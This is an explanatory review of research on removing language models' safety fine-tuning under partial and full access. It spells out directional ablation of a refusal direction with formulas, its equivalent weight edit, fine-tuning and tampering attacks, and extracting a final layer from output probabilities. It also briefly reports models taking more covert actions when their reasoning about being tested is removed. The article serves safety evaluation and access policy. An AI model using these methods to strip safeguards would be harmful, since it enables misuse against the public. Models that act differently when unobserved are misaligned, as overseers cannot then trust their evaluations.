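# How much of a language model's safety training can be removed with partial access to its weights

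## What a safety fine-tune changes and what it means to remove it

A safety fine-tune trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or malware. It happens after the model has learned most of what it knows, and people who can alter the model's internals can undo much of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is much easier with an open-weight model, whose complete weights anyone can download, than with a model that stays on its developer's servers. Someone with access between these two cases may be able to change only the temporary numbers that a model computes, or only some of its weights. How much refusal that person can remove is a separate question from how much someone with all the weights can remove.

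### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Its computations depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The model also computes other numbers, called activations, afresh for each text.

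In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a large body of text. Predicting a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the weights come to encode facts and skills as well as grammar. They also encode hazardous knowledge, unless the developer kept it out of the text.

Nearly all current models are stacks of layers. For each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, travels up through the stack. This running vector is the residual stream (some recent models carry several in parallel). A typical layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result:

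h_new = h + f(h)

Here h is the vector before the block and f(h) is the block's output. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum. Many parts of the network can therefore add a signal that means roughly "refuse this" to the same shared vector.

### What the safety fine-tune adds

A freshly pretrained model mostly just continues text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, and the safety fine-tune is the part of that training that teaches it to refuse. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reviews earlier work and concludes that safety training makes subtle, targeted changes to the weights and leaves most pretrained abilities intact. One finding it cites is that the training mainly shifts the first few tokens of an answer. This is plausible because an answer that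 opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared activations in the pretrained and chat versions of two Llama models from Meta, with 7 and 8 billion weights, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Safe and unsafe instructions formed more clearly separate clusters in the chat versions. Young (2026), summarising this work in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, says the fine-tune made a minimal change to the feed-forward weights that steers unsafe inputs toward the directions those weights map to zero. A chat version differs from its pretrained parent by more than safety training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of that training. Researchers also disagree about the details. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* finds that an earlier account, in which the training works by damping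 a few feed-forward neurons, is incomplete.

Still, safety fine-tuning seems to control whether a model answers without removing the knowledge it would use to answer. Part of this control is simple: activations for refused and answered requests differ along a direction, called the refusal direction, that influences whether the model refuses. Directional ablation removes the component of the activations along this direction, either while the model runs or through an equivalent change to the weights. Practitioners often call the weight-editing version "abliteration", a term used in the titles of some papers cited here.

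### Willing, able, and newly able

An attacker might want a model that is willing to answer harmful requests, one that can answer them well, or one with harmful abilities the original never had. Removing the safety fine-tune addresses only the first goal.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested separately what further training could do to the model's refusals and to its capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Training that targeted only refusal brought the refusal rate close to 0%, while scores on general benchmarks held up. The other kind of training tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

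A model can score poorly on a test because it refuses to answer, even if it has some of the knowledge being tested. On one free-response biology test, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusal and partly to real learning. On a test of debugging laboratory protocols, where refusal had not lowered the score much, the model still scored below the experts after the extra training.

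In the opposite case, the model is willing to comply but not much use. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) applied directional ablation to three code-writing models in *Willing but Unable*. Refusal fell to zero or close to it. For the largest model, the share of answers containing valid code rose from 0% to 95% on one test set and 96.7% on the other. They note that this is not a gain in skill, because the original model refused and so produced no code to check. Young notes that when asked to plant security flaws, the edited models complied, but their success rate depended on their size. Young also cites a study by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais in which removing refusal raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

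Editing a model's refusal behavior also cannot supply knowledge that its weights lack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered biohazard text out of a model's pretraining data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing material through later fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Removing only part of the data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that its biology scores were about what they would have expected without the cut.

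### Counting refusals

The refusal rate, R, is the share of a set of harmful requests that a model refuses. The attack success rate counts from the other side: it is the share of harmful requests that an altered or manipulated model answers, as scored by a judge. The judge is usually a program, and sometimes another language model. If R0 is the refusal rate before a change and R1 the rate after it, the fraction of refusal removed is

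F = (R0 − R1) / R0

F is 1 when the altered model no longer refuses, 0 when it refuses as often as the original, and negative when it refuses more often.

For example, in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) applied directional ablation to an open-weight model with 320 billion weights. On one benchmark of 99 scorable requests, the refusal rate fell from 0.970 to 0.131, so F = (0.970 − 0.131) / 0.970, or about 0.86. The edit removed about 86% of the refusal that the benchmark measured.

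Dividing by R0 can change which result looks worse. On a benchmark with many questions that are merely sensitive, the same model's refusal rate fell from 0.513 before the edit to 0.100 after, a drop of 41 percentage points and an F of 0.81. On a harsher benchmark, the rate fell from 0.993 to 0.380, a larger drop of 61 points but a lower F of 0.62.

The attack success rate is not 1 − R, because some replies are neither refusals nor useful answers. Of the edited models' replies that Young's main judge did not label as refusals, a second classifier found 75.1% harmful in the main part of the study. Across all the edited models, the length limit cut off about two thirds of the non-refusals. Shi and colleagues had the same problem with harmless requests. Their unedited model refused 5 out of 100, but the length limit cut off another 21 replies, so a scorer that counts anything short of a full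 answer as a refusal would have reported a refusal rate of 0.26.

### Why the figures mislead

The biggest weakness is the judge. The simplest kind looks for stock phrases of refusal. Shi and colleagues compared a rule that checks how a reply opens with a judge model that reads the whole reply. The two agreed on 85% to 96% of replies to harmful requests, but the rule missed refusals phrased as sympathy, such as a reply to a question about self-harm that expresses worry and suggests getting help. After the edit, the refusal rate on one benchmark was 0.273 by the rule and 0.380 by the judge model. On another, it was 0.340 by the rule and 0.480 by the judge model, which had counted every request as refused before the edit. If both measures start from a refusal rate of 1, F for the same replies is 0.66 by the rule and 0.52 by the judge model.

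Keyword rules overcount refusals for some models and undercount them for others, so no single correction works for all of them. Young scored 42 edited models, made from older and newer releases of several model families, on 972 harmful requests, using both keyword counts and WildGuard, a model built to label refusals and harmful answers. Over the first 100 tokens of each reply, the average refusal rates from the two methods were only 0.5 percentage points apart, but for a single model they differed by 7.0 points on average, in either direction. Over full replies, the keyword count was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because long, compliant answers often contain a disclaimer that matches the keyword list.

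Editing a model also makes keyword matching and WildGuard agree less. Young measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the main study, the kappa between WildGuard and keyword matching over full replies was 0.73 on the unedited models and 0.40 on the edited ones. Two judge models had a kappa of 0.82 with each other on the edited models, which is some reason to trust them over keywords, but judges can share the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels. An earlier study that Young cites compared judges with human labels and found a kappa of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. These studies use WildGuard on the output of edited models, but nobody has validated it on such output.

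Models used to judge whether answers are harmful can also be unreliable. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested several against 596 human-labelled answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (a recall of 0.974), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (a precision of 0.835). Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the one with the lowest recall missed about 94% of the harmful answers.

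Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a fixed rule did the scoring. With a chat model as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Haiku now looked less resistant than Sonnet. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that judging errors can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Some attacks try a request many times and count as successful if the judge flags any one of the replies, so each extra try adds another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the scores were corrected for false alarms.

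Test requests may also overlap with the ones used to make the change. In the worked example, every benchmark request came from the data used for the edit. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with requests the edit had not used, and refusal fell from 0.990 to 0.152. F is then 0.85, hardly different. Overlap did not create the result in this case, but it took the second test to show that. Young found that 44 of the test requests exactly or nearly matched a prompt in the dataset used for the edits. Without them, two of the study's comparisons were no longer statistically significant.

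F is also noisy. With 99 requests, the 95% interval around a refusal rate of 0.131 runs from 0.078 to 0.212, so F could be between about 0.78 and 0.92 if R0 is held at 0.970. Results also vary when the whole procedure is repeated. When Young edited two smaller models again with a different random seed, refusal on the test requests changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. A difference of a few points between two methods, each run once, is therefore very weak evidence that one works better than the other.

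### The safety gap

None of these measures accounts for what the model knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, tries to combine knowledge and compliance in one number. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the model as released.

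The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one would itself be a hazard. They multiplied two substitutes instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are close to dangerous topics but mostly harmless. The answer letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer, even if it would otherwise refuse, so a refusal is not mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Compliance is measured on a separate set of openly harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and an automated judge decides whether the model answered.

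The table below shows biology results for the Llama 3 family after fine-tuning removed the models' safeguards. The last column is the difference between the two products, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.45 |
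| 8 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 70 (Llama 3.3) | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.65 |

Accuracy barely changes in any row, so Meta's safety training did not remove this knowledge and reversing the training did not add any. The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the harmful questions as released, leaving a smaller difference to measure. Capability after removal rises with each increase in model size, from 0.33 to 0.68, and is probably the more useful number for someone worried about misuse.

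Greater knowledge explains only part of the rise. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy grew by a factor of about 1.5, and compliance after removal grew by a factor of about 1.4. The method of removal matters too. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 98% of the biology questions after directional ablation and 73% after fine-tuning. Ablation also barely changed the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions (0.93 before, 0.92 after), while fine-tuning cut the score to 0.70. Dombrowski and colleagues could not produce a good ablated version of the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so its results come from fine-tuning alone.

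They report that the gap also widens with size in Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. This is broadly true, but for a different reason. Much of the growth comes from larger Qwen models refusing more before fine-tuning, which leaves more refusal to remove. The smallest models hardly refused at all. The 0.5-billion model complied with 74% of the biology questions as released, and fine-tuning meant to remove its safeguards lowered that to 51%, which makes its gap negative. The gap is about 0.41 at 7 billion parameters, then levels off at 0.62 at 32 billion and 0.60 at 72 billion.

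The product is still a rough measure. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 0.25, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still register some dangerous capability. Multiplying the two averages also assumes that a model is as good at the harmful questions it answers as at the harmless ones used to test it. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the measure overstates the danger if the model is worse at the harmful ones. The measure may also understate the danger, since FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, warns that the small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. The two model families the researchers tested had fairly ordinary safety training, with nothing designed to survive tampering.

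## The kinds of partial access an attacker can have

The researchers who removed refusal from gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen models all had the complete weights. Most people who use or study a model have less access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing and are too coarse to predict how much refusal someone could remove. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access is full access to the weights and activations, including the ability to fine-tune, and grey-box access is any limited access in between.

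Other writers use the same words differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals. Writers also disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper, Kolt and colleagues count it as white-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the user can also choose the training objective. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, along with documents and training data. These works are about auditors and investigators, who want to understand a model, so attackers, who want to alter it, call for a different breakdown.

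### Four powers

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of limits that a developer can place on users. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system, or building their own version, to get around the use controls. Both are possible because a developer can let people run a trained model without giving them a copy of it.

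For refusal it helps to split access further, into four powers:

- To see is to read numbers inside the model, such as weights, activations or the probabilities of the next token, as well as the text it produces.
- To change is to alter activations or weights directly. A prompt affects the activations too, but only in ways that some input text could.
- To copy is to take weights away in a usable form. An encrypted file without its key does not count.
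- To run unobserved is to get answers while the developer has no chance to log the request, filter the reply or cut off the user.

An attacker who runs a model unobserved can avoid some of the developer's safeguards without altering the model. Developers rely on filters and monitoring as well as on refusal, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running an open-weight model can easily switch such filters off. The developer cannot recall the model either. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

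### Eight kinds of access

Any chatbot customer can send prompts to a model and read the text it returns. Outside evaluators often get little more access than this, according to Charnock and colleagues, and two of the organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had less than a week. Some evaluators get a "helpful-only" model, which never had the safety training, so there is no refusal to remove even if they can only send prompts.

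The boundary of this category is unclear. Someone who can write the start of a model's answer, or edit its reasoning partway through, controls text that an ordinary customer does not. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that the evaluation group ran with OpenAI. When the researchers removed passages in which the o3 model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This was still an attack on the input, because a model processes its own earlier words as input text.

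Some customers can see the model's probabilities for possible next tokens along with the text, though fewer can than before. An evaluator can use these probabilities to estimate directly how likely a reply is, without sampling it many times. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models do not support them. The user who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* could get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

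A language model computes its scores for tens of thousands of tokens by multiplying one much shorter vector by one matrix, so an attacker who collects enough scores can work out the vector's length and the matrix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to symmetries, for under $20 through ordinary customer access. They estimated that recovering the same matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. They could read this one layer but not change it on OpenAI's servers.

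A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service sends training examples to a company, which trains the model on them and lets the customer send prompts to the result. This changes the model's weights, but the customer never sees them. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new jobs. They can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

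Someone who doesn't run a model can read its activations only if whoever runs it sends them back. Outside researchers can get activations from open-weight models hosted on other people's machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared research service that runs a user's experiment inside a large model, so the user doesn't have to store the weights. The people who can read a closed model's activations are mostly the developer's own staff. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access, partly because activations can contain information that the text lacks. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while analysis of its activations found unspoken signs of test awareness 6.5% of the time.

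Changing activations means writing new values into the model while it runs, which directional ablation at run time requires. Users of the shared service can also do this. In one demonstration, raising the activations of three neurons made a Llama model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Apollo Research asks for "steerable endpoints" separately because an evaluator who can read activations cannot necessarily change them. Such an endpoint might offer only a change that the developer has prepared, which is much more limited than writing any value anywhere.

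Changing some weights means setting particular weights to chosen values and running the model with them while the others stay fixed. A firm might be able to do this if it runs a partly locked model on its own machines, with most layers editable and the rest sealed inside secure hardware. Unlike a fine-tuning customer, the firm can pick the values itself.

An attacker may also have only some of the weights, for example after stealing part of a model's files. The attacker can study and edit those weights, but cannot run the model without the missing ones.

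Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights and can run it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that such a person may not need to edit the weights, because manipulating the prompt, the start of the answer or the activations takes fewer resources.

The table gives the usual case for each kind of access.

| Kind of access | Typical holder | See | Change | Copy | Run unobserved |
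|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Customer | No | No | No | No |
| Seeing output probabilities | Some customers and evaluators | Probabilities | No | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Business customer | No | Weights, through training | No | No |
| Reading activations | Outside researcher | Activations | No | No | No |
| Changing activations | Outside researcher | Usually activations | Activations | No | No |
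| Changing some weights | Firm with a partly locked model | Unlocked weights, activations around them | Unlocked weights, activations around them | Unlocked weights | Often |
| Knowing some weights | Thief with some of the files | Stolen weights | Only in the stolen files | Stolen weights | No |
| Holding and running all weights | Downloader | Everything | Everything | Everything | Yes |

### Which powers bring others

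An attacker who has all the weights and a computer that can run them has full control of the model. A model's activations depend only on its weights and its input, so the attacker can compute, record or overwrite any activation. The attacker can also edit any weight, copy the files and work without any connection to the developer. The main practical obstacle is hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory to run. An attacker can rent that much from a cloud company, which might notice the misuse, but the developer would not.

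Anyone who can copy a model's weights in a usable form can also read them, and anyone who can read them all can nearly always copy them. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement meant to prevent copying, called "de facto white-box" access, in which a user can run any process on a model but cannot take the weights away. The operator then has to monitor what it sends back to the user. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients (numbers showing how the output would respond to small changes inside the model) can help a user reconstruct parts of the model, and perhaps its weights.

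Changing activations can also stand in for changing weights. Suppose one step of a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and an attacker wants to add some change ΔW to those weights. Since

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

the attacker can leave W alone and add ΔWx to the output of the step, with exactly the same result. This takes the ability to read x and write to the output for every token, but no knowledge of W. The attacker still has to find a ΔW that removes refusal, and finding one by training normally takes gradients, which an operator can withhold.

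A fine-tuning customer can change a model's weights without seeing them, while a researcher with read-only access can see activations but change nothing. Neither has more access than the other, so ranking the kinds of access requires choosing a criterion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks them by how close they bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. That criterion is sensible for theft but doesn't work well for refusal, because a fine-tuning customer may be able to weaken refusal without getting any closer to a copy of the model.

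*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a grid to rate six types of evaluator access against seven security risks, with model theft and model manipulation as separate risks. The severity ratings are judgments from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not measurements, and they cover only closed models.

### An adapter, and all layers but one

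A low-rank adapter is a small file that does nothing without its base model. If the base model is public, anyone who receives the adapter can download the base model, combine the two and have all the weights. With a private base model, the recipient can see and copy the adapter but do very little else. An attacker's access therefore depends on what they can combine with the file they receive. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, for example, trains adapters for open-weight models, the largest with over a trillion weights, and customers can download the adapters they have trained. Thinking Machines could monitor the training, which happens on its computers, but it can't see what customers do with the model elsewhere.

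Which piece contains the safety fine-tune also matters. If a developer puts that training in an adapter and publishes it alongside the base model, users can remove the training by leaving the adapter off.

A user who holds every layer but one can see, copy and edit nearly all the weights. If the missing layer is on the developer's server, the user has to send activations there for every token, so the developer can monitor the traffic and stop it. If the layer is in locked hardware on the user's machine, the user can probably run the model unobserved. If the user cannot use the missing layer at all, the model will not work until the user builds a substitute.

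When the hidden layer runs on a server or in locked hardware, the user can normally read its input and output vectors. Any contribution a hidden middle layer makes to refusal goes into the residual stream, which the user can edit before running the next layer. Hiding a middle layer therefore does more to prevent copying than to protect refusal. A hidden final layer is harder to get around because the user controls no later layer where they could undo its contribution.

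Withholding part of a model gives no protection if people can find that part elsewhere. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code for generating text. Shevlane notes that users could find substitute code online to complete the system. Generation code is fairly generic, but a trained layer is specific to its model, so an attacker would have to steal or approximate it.

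### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internals

These distinctions would matter less if prompts could do everything that access to the internals can. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They distinguish input-space attacks, which alter only the text a model receives, from model tampering attacks, which alter its activations or weights. Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly it could behave, because nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues hoped that tampering would give a more cautious estimate.

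Most of the study concerns unlearning (training meant to suppress knowledge) rather than refusal. Che and colleagues took one Llama model with 8 billion weights and applied eight unlearning methods to its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one published by other researchers, for 65 models in all. They tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each model. The tampering attacks included disturbing the activations, deleting some weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text and fine-tuning on biology papers.

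The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. After unlearning, the best model from each of eight methods scored between 0.24 and 0.32, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The most effective prompt attack on each model raised the scores to between 0.27 and 0.39. The most effective tampering attack raised seven of the eight scores to between 0.57 and 0.71, so those models had kept most of the knowledge. The eighth method, designed to resist tampering, held the score to 0.36, but it also damaged the model, whose score on a test of written conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

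Little of the effect probably comes from the models learning the answers from the biology papers used for fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, and that run used papers the researchers had classed as non-hazardous.

The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, Che and colleagues used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known beforehand only to the authors affiliated with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The success of tampering was therefore usually an upper bound on what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed one.

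The evidence on refusal is more limited because it comes from only nine ready-made versions of the same Llama model, including one trained to comply with every request. Tampering worked against all the safety-tuned versions, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Nine models were too few to show whether those vulnerable to tampering were also vulnerable to the study's prompt attacks. All 74 models derive from a single parent model, and other models might behave differently.

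The distinction between inputs and internals is also imprecise. Two of the five prompt attacks use gradients to search for an effective prompt, so finding the prompt requires access to some model's internals, though sending it does not. When Che and colleagues compared which of the 65 models each attack succeeded against, the sharpest division was between fine-tuning on biology papers and all the other attacks. The pattern for attacks on activations was closer to that for prompt attacks. However, the activation attacks they tested were general-purpose disturbances and did not include directional ablation.

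## Access to activations alone

Directional ablation, which Che and colleagues did not test, targets refusal specifically and removes nearly all of it in many chat models. It can do this without changing the stored weights. Whether a model refuses a request depends on its activations, so someone who changes them as they pass through the layers can get the model to answer.

### The refusal direction

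The main evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

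Dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction r, a vector of length 1. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (2.2, 2.1) and the harmless average is (1, 0.5), then d = (1.2, 1.6). Its length is 2, so r = (0.6, 0.8).

The average activations for any two groups of texts will differ, so finding r doesn't show that it affects refusal. The evidence that it does comes from experiments that changed the activations. Adding d made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, a Gemma model replied that it could not say because yoga can be dangerous. When the component along r was removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues don't claim to know what the direction represents. It could be something like "danger", or it could have no simple meaning.

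Directional ablation removes the component with this formula:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how far the vector h extends along r. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the component of h along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting that from h gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r because r·h′ = 0.864 − 0.864 = 0.

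Removing the component of h along r leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. This preserves all but one of several thousand dimensions, which helps explain why the models otherwise behave much as before. A later layer can add the component back, so Arditi and colleagues removed it after every block and for every token.

### The same change in the weights

Each block finishes by multiplying some input t by a matrix W and adding the result to the residual stream, so the new vector is h + Wt. Ablating that vector gives

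h − r(r·h) + (W − r rᵀW)t

If every earlier step has had the same treatment, h has no component along r and the middle term is zero. What remains is h + W′t, where

W′ = W − r rᵀW

This is the original step with a different matrix. To get W′, an attacker applies the projection to each column of W, so a column (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08). Doing this to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into their first vectors, and to any constant terms, produces a model that never writes along r. Its answers are the same as those of the original model under ablation at run time. (If the attacker can edit only some of the matrices, the others can still write along r.)

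Being able to change a model's activations differs little from being able to change its weights. The difference is that someone who edits the weights has a file they can pass on to people who know nothing about refusal directions, while a user who can only change activations does not. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of making such a file at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

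### How much refusal it removes

For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with subtracting d from the activations at a single layer and with fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The refusal score is the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that a Meta classifier labelled safe. The last column measures how badly the altered model predicts the original model's answers to harmless requests, so lower is better.

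| Change to the model | Refusal score | Safety score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction at one layer | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.273 |

By the refusal score, ablation removed about 99% of refusal and fine-tuning removed all of it. The safety scores differ more, by 7 points, but the main test used 100 requests, so that gap could be chance. Some of the replies that were not refusals were harmless. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one edited Gemma model described mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is closer to a recipe for bath salts than for an explosive.

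Subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did, but it did more damage. It shifts every activation by the same amount, so it pushes activations for harmless requests, which had little to remove, outside their usual range. Subtraction works from one layer, though, so an attacker who can write to only one layer can still suppress refusal, with some loss of quality.

Ablation lowered the 13 models' scores by less than 1% on average across most general benchmarks. Some scores fell further, such as that of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, and a less cautious model will answer these differently.

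The system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can also greatly change how many harmful requests an edited model answers. On another benchmark, the edited Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of harmful requests with no system prompt and 22.6% with its default prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The 70-billion-parameter version answered 62.9% and 4.4%, respectively. An edited Qwen model similar in size to the smaller Llama answered about three quarters with or without a system prompt, even when the prompt was Llama's, so the prompt's wording does not fully explain the drop in Llama.

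Arditi and colleagues point out that an attacker with all the weights can leave out the system prompt. A hosted service may require its own prompt, in which case a user who can only change activations could, for some models, remove far less refusal than someone who has downloaded the same model. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real service, and requiring a prompt would not help protect a model that behaves like Qwen.

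These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not hold at larger scale. But the 320-billion-weight model that Shi and colleagues edited in 2026 lost about 86% of its refusal on one benchmark, so size alone has not given much protection. Training a model to resist ablation may protect it more.

### Reading activations and changing them

Computing the refusal direction r requires only reading activations, so a user with read-only access to a hosted model could estimate it quite accurately. The model would keep refusing unless the user could also change its activations.

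Reading activations may still help someone design a prompt. Arditi and colleagues studied one string of apparent gibberish in one small Qwen model, and found that adding it to harmful requests lowered the component along r to about the level seen for harmless requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later studied other refusal directions. They searched for strings that suppressed a chosen direction, and these got past refusal 36% of the time. But their search used gradients, which a read-only user might not have.

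Reading activations is probably more useful to a defender, because they carry information about whether a request is harmful that is separate from whether the model will refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered mainly by whether the instruction was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations fell in the harmful cluster at the earlier position and in the accepted cluster at the later one.

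Clustering shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that separates harmfulness from refusal. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. A model that judged the request harmful therefore had to answer with a word that sounds like agreement, and one that judged it harmless had to answer with a word that sounds like refusal. When the researchers pushed the activations for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to flip from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Pushing the activations for harmful requests backward along the refusal direction did not make the models call those requests harmless.

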